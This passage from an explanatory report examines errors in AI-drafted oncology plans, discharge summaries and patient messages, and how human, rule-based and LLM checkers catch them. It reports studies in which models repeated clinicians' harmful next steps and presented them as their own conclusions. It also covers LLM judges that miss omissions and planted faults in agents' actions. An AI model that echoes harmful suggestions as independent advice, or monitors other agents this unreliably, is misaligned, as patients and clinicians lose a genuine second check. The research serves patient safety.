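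One oncologist checked every claim in ten AI-generated treatment plans and found 75 errors, even though an AI fact-checker had already reviewed the drafts. All ten plans came from one of the best-scoring set-ups, which used Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Type of error | Count | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect justification | 17 | The recommendation was right but the reason was wrong |
| Incorrect recommendation | 15 | The advice was wrong or imprecise |
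| Citation error | 12 | The reference exists but doesn't support the claim |
| Missing recommendation | 12 | The plan left out something relevant |
| Overconfident statement | 8 | The evidence or the case summary was too thin for the claim |
| Incomplete justification | 5 | The reason was partly right but left out something important |
| Outdated claim | 4 | The claim used to be correct |
| Invented reference | 2 | The document doesn't exist |

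Only 27 of the 75 errors were wrong or missing recommendations. Another 36 concerned the reasons or references that the plan gave for its advice.

The review took 15 hours and 45 minutes, and the hardest case took two and a half hours. Each plan took about 1 hour 35 minutes on average, more than three times as long as most reviewers spent on a plan from the RPA. Almeida and colleagues point out that clinicians rarely have this much time and might prefer to search trusted sources themselves.

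A busy clinician would check less and presumably find fewer errors. Even the count of 75 may be too low, because no second oncologist reviewed the same plans. The researchers also did not grade the errors by potential harm, so the total includes both trivial and serious mistakes.

### Why a careful reader can miss them

LLMs write fluently whether or not the content is right. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that their output is often indistinguishable from what experts write. A clumsy sentence or hesitant tone can show where a human colleague was unsure, but the eight overconfident statements in the breast cancer plans sounded certain where the evidence was uncertain.

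Wrong advice is also mixed with right advice, so a reviewer who has confirmed the first six recommendations in a plan may naturally read the seventh less critically. The 17 incorrect justifications are a special case, because each accompanied a recommendation that the oncologist accepted. A doctor who already agrees with the treatment has little reason to examine the argument for it. But the wrong reason can cause trouble later, for example if the patient's condition changes and the doctor relies on that reason to decide whether to continue treatment.

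Bad explanations can also influence the reader's own reasoning. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve them compared with no explanation. The participants were novices and the task was diagnosis, so the result may not apply to experienced doctors reviewing a treatment plan.

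References make a claim look as if someone has already checked it. An invented reference is fairly easy to catch, because a search for the title finds nothing. To catch a real reference that doesn't support the claim, the reviewer has to open the paper and compare the two. In the ten breast cancer plans, such references outnumbered invented ones by six to one. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* reported that 30% of the individual statements from GPT-4, a much earlier model, lacked support from the sources it cited, even when the model could look sources up.

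An outdated claim may be hard to notice because a clinician who trained when it was correct may remember it as true.

Omissions, which leave no text for a clinician to question, accounted for 12 of the 75 errors in the breast cancer plans, fewer than the wrong recommendations. They seem to be more prominent when LLMs summarise medical information. In Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues' *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), clinicians examined 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* gives the study's rates as 1.47% for invented content and 3.45% for omissions.

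### Omissions during a hospital stay

A hospital patient's treatment plan changes as results come in, so an action needed on Monday may not appear until Wednesday. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of failure in 300 cases: 96 cardiology admissions to a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from an American database and 108 teaching cases from several specialties.

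The researchers replayed each case in steps. At each step, an AI system received only the evidence doctors could have had by then, and had to decide on tests, treatment and whether the patient should stay or go home. No patient received the care it chose. Three annotators with clinical backgrounds rated how much harm each decision in a sample of these sequences could have caused if someone had followed it, and senior physicians settled the larger disagreements.

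Many AI systems made unsafe decisions before reaching the right diagnosis. Among cases that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, at least one decision could have caused moderate or severe harm in 55% of the Chinese cases, 76% of the American cases and about 40% of the teaching cases. A reviewer who checked only the final diagnosis would have missed these decisions.

The most common failure in the Chinese cases was omitting a time-critical action, at 42.0%, compared with 15.0% for settling on a diagnosis too early. For example, a plan might fail to start an antiplatelet drug, which helps prevent clots, on the first day. The share of potentially harmful decisions rose during the stay, from 23% at admission to 29% at the last decision before discharge.

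The 55% is an average over systems of very different quality, including a small open model with seven billion parameters. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest commercial system in the study, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese cases. In 35.2% of those cases, it still made a potentially harmful decision.

These percentages depend heavily on who is judging. In a pilot exercise, ten annotators judged whether each of the same 50 errors could cause moderate or severe harm. Their agreement was only 0.16 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. The annotators also knew each patient's final diagnosis. They were told to consider only the evidence available at the time, but hindsight can make an omission look more obvious than it was.

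### What happens after a correction

Clinicians who find an error in an LLM's plan can fix the text themselves or tell the system what is wrong and let it revise the plan. Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested the second approach on 150 errors. They stopped each case at the first decision with a serious error, then continued it with different kinds of feedback. In one version, they told the system only that its decision had been rejected and that it should reconsider. In another, they explained the problem, the right action and the reason for that action.

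A bare rejection resolved 24.8% of the errors by the next step, compared with 73.6% for the full correction. The same correction worked about as well in ordinary prose as in a structured form (72.6%), so the content mattered much more than the layout.

But repairing the error often didn't make the patient's care safe. The researchers followed each case for two more steps and counted a recovery as safe only if the error was gone, the next decision was at least defensible, and no new potentially unsafe problem appeared.

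| Outcome after a full correction | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Safe recovery | 39.6% |
| Error repaired, but a new potentially unsafe problem followed | 21.4% |
| Error repaired, but the decision was still not defensible | 12.6% |
| Error not repaired | 26.4% |

New, unrelated safety problems were more common after a full correction (30.2%) than after a bare rejection (19.7%). The corrections themselves were rarely at fault. Chen, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the systems kept relying on a correction after the evidence had changed. For example, a doctor might tell the system to add a blood thinner because a scan suggests a clot. If the next day's results show internal bleeding, the system might still keep the drug in the plan because the doctor asked for it.

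The difference of 10.5 percentage points is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1). Bare rejection left three quarters of the original errors in place, so the difference doesn't make it the safer choice. A clinician who sends a correction should explain it, then review the whole revised plan instead of checking only that the error is gone.

The experiment also leaves out the hardest part of the reviewer's job, which is noticing the errors. Every error had already been found, and the researchers prepared the corrections in advance. In a clinic, the system receives a correction only if the clinician notices that something is wrong.

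### What doctors catch in discharge papers

The most direct evidence on noticing errors comes from discharge documents, which tell the patient and the next doctor what happened in hospital and what to do afterwards. Writing them is similar to treatment planning, except that a doctor has normally decided on the treatment before the LLM writes about it.

Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, describes a trial at a children's emergency department that randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents assembled from standard templates or drafted by an LLM. The analysis covered 117 of the children, 58 of whom had LLM drafts. Doctors reviewed the drafts before signing them. The LLM made the errors itself, rather than researchers planting them. The table shows what happened to two common types of error.

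| Type of error | Errors in the drafts | Corrected by doctors | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition that the patient's record didn't support | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded into the wrong words | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

The numbers are small, and several errors may have come from the same document, but the difference is large. An unsupported addition, such as a symptom the doctor doesn't remember, gives the doctor a reason to check. A wrongly expanded abbreviation replaces something that is in the record. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. Both are ordinary medical terms, and a doctor who knows which one was meant may see it instead of the one on the screen.

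Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so a hospital that tracked only how often they edited would conclude that they were reviewing carefully. The missed errors seem to have done little damage. The trial's raters found no discrepancy they considered seriously consequential in any of the 117 final records, and families understood their instructions about equally well in both groups. The trial did not follow the children's health after discharge.

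Evidence from NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, also suggests that doctors can trust a polished draft too much. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reports that residents edited a smaller share of AI-generated discharge summaries. The senior doctors who read the notes afterwards flagged more inaccuracies in the ones that began as AI drafts, so the residents probably weren't editing less because the drafts were better. The hospital has since linked every fact in an AI summary to its source, which should help with unsupported statements but will help less with omissions, because a missing fact has no link.

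Reviewers can also introduce omissions. JUCM, an urgent care journal, summarises a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians produced discharge notes for 50 cases. Judges rated the notes for completeness from 1 to 5. The AI drafts averaged 4.34 before editing and 4.23 afterwards, compared with 4.03 for notes the physicians wrote without AI. The score may have fallen after editing because the physicians deliberately cut details they thought unnecessary. The edited notes were also more correct than the manual ones.

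Other studies of discharge summaries are fairly reassuring about harm. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* covers 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. The AI narratives were more likely to contain errors than those written by physicians, but the errors scored low for harmfulness, and reviewers liked both versions equally. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes a study of 384 discharges in which physicians used AI text in 57% of their final notes. The main remaining concern was missing details.

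### Errors in draft replies to patients

Replies to patients' online messages are a little closer to treatment planning, because a reply may tell a patient whether to change a dose or come in for a test. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) identifies 59 types of error in AI drafts written for clinicians at Stanford. These include errors in clinical reasoning, clarity, privacy, bias and accessibility.

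A physician then reviewed 100 of the drafts, together with the patients' records, and found errors in 57. That rate overstates how often drafts are wrong, because the researchers chose the sample so that an automated check had already flagged about half the drafts. In the larger set of 1,570 messages, the check flagged only about a fifth.

The physician found errors of clinical reasoning in 54 drafts and problems with clarity or tone in only 16. Many of the reasoning errors involved recommendations that broke the clinic's usual procedures. Such a draft can be medically sensible and still send the patient to the wrong place, and someone who doesn't know how the clinic works would have no reason to question it.

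This study counted the errors in drafts, not the errors that remained in the replies clinicians sent. The physician was also looking for errors and had a long list of possible types to consult, so a clinician working through a full inbox would probably find fewer.

### When the AI repeats the clinician's mistake

Reviewers find errors partly by noticing where the draft differs from what they expected. This doesn't work if the draft repeats the reviewer's own mistake. Lopez, Everett and colleagues simulated this situation with 61 published case records and 21 versions of eight AI models (*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, 2026).

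Each model first worked on a case alone. The researchers then gave it the same case with a clinician's suggested diagnoses and next steps, and told it to analyze the case independently. In one condition, the clinician's list lacked the correct diagnosis, and the next steps were ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest. Experts rated how much harm each step could do.

Many models repeated the harmful steps in their own recommendations. GPT-4o, one of the two worst, repeated 90% of the steps that experts rated as severely harmful and 78% of those that could have led to death. The best version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 31% and 11%, respectively. The models presented these steps as their own conclusions, so a clinician could easily mistake the repetition for an independent second opinion.

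The study covers diagnosis and immediate next steps more than full treatment plans, and its clinicians were simulated. But treatment planning has the same weakness if the doctor types a preferred treatment into the prompt.

Leaving the clinician's opinion out of the prompt would avoid the problem, but it would also give up a benefit. Models given an expert's reasoning included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often, though partly because they copied the expert. Telling the models that the clinician was unsure kept much of this benefit and reduced the harmful echoing in the three models tested.

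Another safeguard was to run the same case 20 times and keep only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the average share of repeated steps that could have led to death from 32% to 5%. This filter might also remove correct advice that the model gives only occasionally, replacing a visible error with an omission.

### Tests that look like thoroughness

An unnecessary test is an error, just as an omission is. It costs money and can delay treatment, and a false positive may lead to further procedures that the patient doesn't need. Unnecessary tests are easy to approve because each one seems sensible in isolation and the plan as a whole looks careful. A reviewer who worries about omissions may also welcome a long list of tests.

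Evaluators differ on how seriously to treat recommendations for unnecessary tests. Chen, Jiang and colleagues scored clinical validity separately from potential harm, partly because a test can be unjustified without putting the patient in much danger. Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, was stricter when it audited an early version of its own AI adviser. Its reviewers rated each piece of advice from 1 to 5, where 1 meant actively harmful, and encouraging a clinician to order unnecessary tests was one example of advice that deserved a 1. None of the 100 cases received that score.

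A reviewer can ask whether a test's result would change what the doctor does. If it wouldn't, the test probably doesn't belong in the plan.

### When the AI checks the clinician

Treatment plans written by people also contain many errors, and the strongest evidence that LLMs can reduce them comes from a study at Penda's clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, where about half the clinicians had access to a tool called AI Consult. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship.

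AI Consult reverses the roles described so far. The clinician writes the notes, diagnosis and prescription, and an LLM checks them in the background. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow one signals advice that the clinician can ignore. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing. In one case, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

Independent physicians then checked the records of a sample of visits for errors. The clinicians with AI Consult made 13% fewer treatment errors, 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 10% fewer errors in ordering tests. The tool prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14. Together with the 13% reduction, this implies that treatment errors occurred in roughly 55% of visits without the tool and 48% with it.

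The benefit to patients is less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The physicians judged the written records, so some of the improvement could reflect better notes rather than better treatment. Penda, which built the tool, and OpenAI, which supplied the model, collaborated on the study, so independent replication would be valuable.

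One reason the tool helped may be that clinicians had to form their own view before they saw the AI's, which should make them less likely to adopt a bad suggestion by default. With the earlier version, which clinicians had to open themselves, Penda also found many cases where they ignored correct advice. However, the new tool ran on GPT-4o, one of the models that most often repeated a clinician's harmful suggestions in Lopez and colleagues' simulations. AI Consult's prompt includes an instruction to look for problems, which may counteract this tendency, but a mistake made by both the clinician and the model could still get a green mark.

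Korom and colleagues found no case in Penda's patient safety reports where the tool's advice had actively caused harm, but such reports include only harm that somebody noticed and connected to the advice. Chen, Jiang and colleagues cite a later safety study of an LLM adviser in African primary care, which found that 67 of 115 actively harmful recommendations (58%) reached the final clinical documentation. That study shares several authors with the Penda study.

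Both results can be true. The 13% reduction is a net figure, so it accounts for any treatment errors that the tool introduced and the physicians recognised. A tool can prevent more errors than it causes even if clinicians accept most of its harmful advice, as long as that advice is rare.

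## How several checks work together

A doctor, a physicist and the therapists who deliver the treatment all check a radiotherapy plan. Many departments also discuss it at chart rounds, a regular meeting where radiation oncologists review one another's plans. Each of these checks misses errors. Physicists caught 67% of the errors planted in mock charts. *A digital physician peer to automatically detect erroneous prescriptions in radiotherapy* (Li, Wright and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which researchers slipped anomalous cases into chart rounds over nine weeks, and the doctors also detected 67% of them. Several imperfect checks can together catch nearly all errors, provided they don't all miss the same ones.

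### Multiplying the miss rates

Checks fail independently if a miss by one says nothing about whether the next will miss too. An error then reaches the patient only if every check happens to miss it, so the miss rates multiply:

combined detection rate = 1 − (first miss rate × second miss rate × third miss rate)

Three checks that each catch 67% of errors miss 33% each. Together they miss 0.33 × 0.33 × 0.33, or about 4%, so they catch about 96%. Three checks that each catch 10% together miss 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so they catch only about 27%. It would take 22 such checks to catch 90%.

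The formula overstates how many errors reviewers catch when they all miss the same kind. Suppose a clinic's plans contain 100 errors, 20 of which are wrong margins that none of its three reviewers looks for. Each reviewer still finds 67 of the other 80 errors. Together they find nearly all 80, so the combined rate is about 80% instead of the formula's 96%. A fourth reviewer who also doesn't look for wrong margins would find almost no additional errors.

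In a real example from the margin study, two of the five physicists never commented on margins. Of the ten possible pairs, nine would have caught every wrong margin, and the pair made up of those two would have missed them all.

Reviewers can also miss the same error because each assumes that someone else has checked for it. In their analysis of the RPA, Kisling and colleagues listed the risk that the doctor does not review the plan comprehensively. They gave it a severity of 10 and a detectability of 10, the worst possible scores, and an RPN of 300. A physicist who sees an approved plan cannot easily tell whether the doctor reviewed it carefully.

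Software engineers once assumed that independently written programs would fail independently. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment with 27 independently written versions of a program, each run through a million tests. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so even programs with different designs tend to fail on the same ones. Clinicians and software may likewise fail on the same difficult cases.

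### How many checks could have caught an error

The main attempt to measure how well radiotherapy checks detect errors together is a 2012 paper by Ford, Terezakis and colleagues, *Quality control quantification (QCQ)*. They collected 4,407 incidents that staff at two academic clinics had reported between 2007 and 2010, none of which had harmed a patient. They then took the 292 incidents with high potential severity, plus a random sample of 30 minor ones, and judged which of 15 common checks could have detected each.

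Physics plan review could have detected 63% of the errors, and no other single check could have detected half. A combination of seven checks could have detected 97%, and adding more did not raise that figure. The best combination included the physicist's and doctor's plan reviews, a weekly physics check of the patient's chart, a pause by the therapists before treatment, checklists, and portal dosimetry during treatment.

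The 97% is an upper limit, because Ford and colleagues asked whether a check could have caught an error, not whether it did. *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors* (Gopan, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) shows how large the difference can be. They studied 356 potentially serious near misses that arose before the physics review at their hospital. The review caught or could have caught 180 of them. Of these, 125 reached the physicist, who caught 47 (38%).

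Ford and colleagues found that, on average, four checks could have detected each high-severity incident. If each check independently had a 38% chance of detecting an incident, four together would detect about 85% (1 − 0.62⁴). An error that only one check can detect would have a 38% chance of being found. These figures are illustrative, since the 38% comes from one check at one hospital, but they suggest that the actual detection rate is well below 97%.

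Estimates for individual checks also vary between studies. In *A Quantification of the Effectiveness of Standard QA Measures*, Ford, Terezakis and colleagues (2011) judged that portal dosimetry during treatment could have detected 83% of 250 near misses. The 2012 analysis put every check except physics plan review below 50%. Elekta, which makes radiotherapy equipment, partly funded the 2011 study.

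Both analyses found little value in measuring the beams before treatment, a routine test for complex plans. In 2011, its estimated detection rate was close to zero. The test checks whether the machine delivers the plan as written, so a wrong plan delivered accurately will pass. Portal dosimetry during treatment can catch errors that arise later, but by then the patient has received some radiation.

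### Software that applies fixed rules

The simplest automated checker compares the plan in the planning system with the record-and-verify system, which holds the settings for the treatment machine. It reports any mismatch in values such as the prescription, beam angles and number of sessions. It may then check the plan against the clinic's own rules, such as dose limits or naming conventions. A physicist investigates whatever it flags.

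Automating checks can save a lot of work. *Efficiency and safety increases* describes a hospital where initial chart checks took the equivalent of 2.2 full-time physicists. It attributes the slow spread of automation to the effort of writing and testing the software before a clinic sees any benefit.

Cleveland Clinic's *Automated screening reduces errors in radiation treatment planning* gives some evidence from routine use of a rule-based checker, which the hospital introduced in 2014. Reported planning errors fell by 24% the next year and by a further 59% the year after. Errors in the two most serious categories dropped from 14 in 2014 to 3 in 2015, and stayed at 5 or fewer a year until 2018. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed.

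The share of errors that rules can catch depends on which errors a clinic makes. Gopan, Zeng and colleagues estimated that software could have detected 29% of the events in their own hospital's records and 64% of those in an international database. At their hospital, verifying the isocentre was the most productive part of the physics review, accounting for 39 of the 180 detectable events. *Quantifying the Effectiveness of the Physics Pre-Treatment Plan Review* (2015), an earlier analysis from the University of Washington, describes this check as difficult to automate. Semeniuk and Wroe think the main benefit of their own checker is that it gives physicists more time for items that need more skill.

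Comparing two systems can't reveal an error they share, such as a wrong prescription entered on the RPA's form. To catch that, the checker needs a separate record of what the doctor intended, or some idea of what is normal for such a patient.

### Flagging unusual prescriptions

Li and colleagues took the second approach. Their model uses two steps to compare a new prescription with 2,504 earlier treatment records for chest cancers at Johns Hopkins.

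The first step asks whether the prescription itself is unusual. The model rescales the number of sessions (f) and the dose per session (d) to run from 0 to 1, then calculates the distance between the new patient's prescription and each earlier one:

distance = √[(f_new − f_old)² + (d_new − d_old)²]

One check averages the distances between a new prescription and the closest earlier ones, and flags the new one if the average exceeds a threshold. For example, a doctor prescribed five sessions of 4 gray, but a trainee planned four sessions of 5 gray. Both total 20 gray, which made the mistake hard to see. Five sessions of 4 gray was common in the hospital's records, but four sessions of 5 gray almost never appeared.

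The second step checks whether a common prescription suits this patient. The model finds earlier patients with the same or a very similar prescription and compares their age, diagnosis, treatment intent and other features with the new patient's. For a category such as diagnosis, the difference is 0 if the patients match and 1 if they don't, and for a number such as age, it is the gap between them divided by the full range. The model flags the patient if the average difference is too large.

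This step is meant to catch mistakes like one that a radiation oncologist described to Li and colleagues. A patient with small-cell lung cancer should have received 45 gray in 30 sessions of 1.5 gray, two a day, but the prescription was for 25 sessions of 1.8 gray, also two a day. That is a normal dose for oesophageal cancer when given once a day, so the numbers looked familiar. Staff discovered the error halfway through treatment, when the side effects were worse than expected.

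The model made nine mistakes in a test on 47 cases, 17 of which had simulated anomalies. It performed slightly better than each of three experienced radiation oncologists and missed the fewest anomalies.

The three oncologists also tended to make errors on the same cases. At least one of them was wrong in 24 cases, and all three were wrong in five. If their errors had been independent, the 24 cases would imply that each oncologist was wrong about 21% of the time, and all three would have been wrong together in about 0.5 cases, a tenth of the actual number. The overlap may be partly because some of the "correct" answers were debatable.

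Thropp, Hepel and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of a Novel Data-Driven Algorithm to Detect Atypical Prescriptions*, retrained the model on records from another hospital group and added brain tumours. They report F1 scores of 90% to 99%. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are real:

F1 = 2 × detection rate × share of flags that are real ÷ (detection rate + share of flags that are real)

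These scores overstate how well the model would perform in a clinic, because two thirds of the test records were anomalies. The model flagged 264 of 360 records, although only 240 were anomalous, so it wrongly flagged at least 24 of the 120 normal records, or at least 20%. Thropp and colleagues cite a study that found 12 prescription errors in 5,635 treatments, or about 0.2%. At that rate, 1,000 prescriptions would contain about two errors, and the model would raise about 200 false alarms, so roughly one flag in 100 would be real.

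A radiation oncologist reviewed 20 false alarms without knowing how the test had classified them, and judged five to be valid or appropriate for review. He also judged four of 40 simulated anomalies to be normal.

The model treats a hospital's past practice as normal. It flags a new treatment schedule until enough patients have received it, and may pass an outdated one because it was once common. Thropp and colleagues gave more weight to recent records in one group of patients, which raised the F1 score from 90% to 95%. The model also can't check margins because they are not among its inputs, and it would probably pass a default prescription that a doctor forgot to change.

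### A checker that didn't travel well

A Bayesian network checks more parts of the plan for errors. It learns from earlier plans how likely each setting is, given the others, and flags improbable combinations. Researchers planted common errors in data from 5,238 patients at the Maastro Clinic in the Netherlands, then tested a network on that data.

They measured the network's performance with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct value. Guessing gives 50%. The network scored 68% at Maastro, compared with 89% at the hospital that developed it. It did well on errors in the angle of the treatment table (90%) but was close to guessing on errors in the dose to the planning target volume (55%).

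The network had to flag 84% to 90% of all values to catch 95% to 99% of the errors, so a physicist would still have to check nearly everything. Settings that are unusual at one hospital may be routine at another, so a clinic needs to test such a checker on its own plans before relying on it.

### Checking contours automatically

Similar tools exist for contours. In *Advances in Automated Quality Assurance*, Wu describes one that Phillip Chlap presented for TOPGEAR, a stomach cancer trial. Neural networks trained on a small set of approved contours predict a band where the edge of the clinical target volume (CTV) should lie. The software then measures how far the doctor's contour falls outside the band.

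The best version, which looked for contours that were too small, detected 91% of protocol violations in 50 test cases, with a false-positive rate of 39%. Wu suggests it could halve the number of contours people have to review. The organ-contour tool by Poel, Kamath and colleagues makes a similar trade-off.

The checker will miss an error inside the predicted band, and it may flag a correct contour that falls outside the band because the anatomy is unusual. It should also be trained on different contours from those used to train the software that drew the outline, or both may make the same mistake.

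### Language models as checkers

It is hard to write fixed rules for checking plans written in prose, so developers increasingly use a second LLM to review the first one's work. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six openly available models in this role. The models reviewed the actions of AI agents that looked up laboratory results and ordered drugs, tests and referrals in a simulated medical record system. Ghafouri created 416 faulty versions by planting one fault in each copy of a correct sequence of actions.

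For comparison, Ghafouri ran a rule-based program on the same faults. The table shows how many faults the program detected and how many a majority of the six models detected.

| Planted fault | Rule-based program | Majority of six LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 0% | 100% |
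| Required laboratory check skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Order reported as placed but never sent | 100% | 90% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 100% | 85% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 70% | 35% |
| All faults | 71% | 87% |

The models were generally better at noticing wrong values in an order than at noticing missing steps. The main exception was a reported value that contradicted the record. In nine of 40 reviewed cases where a model had passed a faulty sequence as safe, its explanation mentioned such a contradiction. Medical training did not guarantee better checking. MedGemma, a model tuned for medicine, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five models flagged all nine.

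The program and the models together detected 97% of the faults. This is close to the 96% expected if their misses were independent (1 − 0.29 × 0.13), because each was good at detecting faults that the other often missed. Combining the six models helped much less. Individual models caught 84% of the faults on average, so a majority vote among six independent checkers would have caught about 94%. The actual vote caught 87%, because the models tended to miss the same faults.

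The 97% probably overstates how well the combination works. Ghafouri wrote the program's rules for these particular tasks and used the program to select the correct sequences, so the program could not raise a false alarm on them. The models did raise false alarms, and if 1% of sequences were faulty, only 25% of the best model's warnings would be real. The tasks were also short, and no clinician reviewed the severity ratings.

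How well the models detected errors depended heavily on the information they had. With only the final answer, they could not tell faulty sequences from correct ones and flagged 56% of the correct ones. They did better when they had the actions and, above all, the data from the medical record. Adding the first AI's reasoning gave no overall benefit and made the models worse at spotting misreported values, perhaps because the reasoning supplied a plausible explanation for those values.

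### Omissions in AI-written notes

The models did well at finding skipped laboratory checks, but another study found LLM checkers almost useless for finding omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made 500 pairs of AI-written consultation notes that differed by a single error and asked LLMs to score each note against the transcript. An LLM succeeded if it scored the flawed note lower, so guessing would succeed half the time.

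Across eight versions of the checker, the success rate was 79% to 94% when the error added or altered something, but 50% to 63% when it left something out. When given one note at a time, none of the versions reliably flagged notes with omissions more often than perfect notes. Changing the wording of the request or taking a vote among several answers didn't solve the problem.

The two studies probably differ because it was clearer in one than in the other what the checker should look for. If a task requires a potassium test before a potassium order, the checker can look for that specific step. But a conversation with a patient contains dozens of facts, and nothing in the note shows which one was left out.

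Fox and colleagues improved detection by having the software first list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. One version detected 25% of the flawed notes with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, and another detected 37% with a rate of 6.2%. Both missed most omissions, and neither worked well when the missing fact was repeated elsewhere in the note.

People may be better than LLMs at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other mistakes. If that holds for treatment plans, a clinician who looks mainly for omissions would complement an LLM that checks the plan's contents.

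### Measuring whether two readers make the same mistakes

Amoei and colleagues argue that a hospital should judge an AI checker by how much its errors overlap with those of the hospital's clinicians, as well as by its accuracy. They propose an audit in which a clinician and an AI model work on the same cases separately. The hospital then counts the cases that both got right, that only one got wrong, and that both got wrong.

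In an invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075), but the 1.5% overlap is about twice that. The model is right in 84% of the cases the clinician gets wrong, compared with 92.5% under independence. It is still a useful second reader, but less useful than its accuracy suggests.

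The audit would be hard to carry out. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the overlap is more than 1.2 times what would be expected from independent errors, and treating the result as inconclusive if the confidence interval includes that threshold. At the error rates in their example, a model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases. Even with 20,000 cases, it would pass only 60%. Few hospitals could have experts judge that many cases, and those that could would have to repeat the work whenever the model changed. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a comparison.

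They also recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the model's. Otherwise, the two judgements may no longer be independent. They cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, in which the model reproduced all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, and in 3% when it answered first. A hospital can apply this advice without an audit, but a doctor checking a finished draft has already seen the AI's answer.

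### Remedies for wrong margins

After the margin study, Court and colleagues held a discussion with the participants and ranked six remedies by likely effectiveness. They say further work is needed to show whether these remedies work. The table lists them in order.

| Remedy | Intended effect | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Default margins set by each clinic | Users seldom have to type a margin | No test on margin errors |
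| Alert when a user changes the default | The user reconsiders while the form is still open | Support from research on other warnings, but no test on margin errors |
| Checklist | The physicist remembers to check the margin | Favourable tests on RPA plans, but with other errors |
| Automated verification | Software compares the margin with the clinic's rule | Support for automated plan checks in general, but no test of this one |
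| Setting expectations in training | Users know that margin errors are hard to find | No test on margin errors |
| Warnings in the user guide | Readers learn about the risk | No test on margin errors, and many users don't read guides |

The two cues that Court and colleagues did test, labels in the PTV names and reference outlines, both failed.

The RPA's developers are already adding the first two remedies to the form: a default margin and an alert when a user changes it. The default prevents typing mistakes, and the alert would warn a user who changed it by accident. But neither would help if a patient needed a different margin and the user forgot to change the default. A clinic that set the wrong default would also repeat the mistake for every patient. And if users often have good reason to change the margin, they may start dismissing the alert without reading it.

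Automated verification comes fourth in the ranking, but it does not depend on the user's attention. The software would recreate the PTV from the CTV in the clinic's own planning system and measure the distance between the two versions in three dimensions. Differences between planning systems should be within about 1 mm, so the software should detect a wrong 3 mm margin on most sides of the prostate, though perhaps not at the back, where the margin is only 1 mm too small.

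This check works only if the software takes the expected margin from the clinic's protocol. If it takes the margin from the service request, it will recreate the wrong margin and find no discrepancy. Recalculating the dose has a similar weakness. It can reveal a fault in the dose software, but it can't reveal that the target is too small, because it uses the PTV already in the plan.

Court and colleagues expect training to help less than changes to the software, which affect every user. Training reaches only those who attend, and people forget the details.

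### Practising on deliberately poor plans

Training may help reviewers more with errors they can learn to recognise with practice. Trainees in a clinic mostly see plans that experienced staff have already made acceptable, and a small department may rarely treat some cancers.

Gay, Gronberg and colleagues, in *Intentional creation of suboptimal, realistic dose distributions*, developed a way to produce bad examples on demand. A neural network first generates a good dose distribution for a patient. Software then worsens it by a chosen amount, either by raising the dose to an organ, making the high-dose region fit the target less closely, or adding a spot of excessive dose inside the target. Experienced clinicians rated the results as realistic overall, which matters because trainees could otherwise learn to spot the signs of an artificial plan.

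The method has since become part of a web-based simulator, where trainees review a poor plan, compare it with a good one and practise improving it. Using the simulator was associated with a rise of more than 10 percentage points in scores on a plan review test. The test did not measure how many errors users later caught in real patients' plans.

All three kinds of poor plan have faults visible in the dose, so practice with them would not prepare a reviewer to catch a wrong margin. A training set could also include plans with wrong margins, but trainees would need the clinic's protocol beside the plan and a reliable way to measure the margin.

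## What missed errors do to patients

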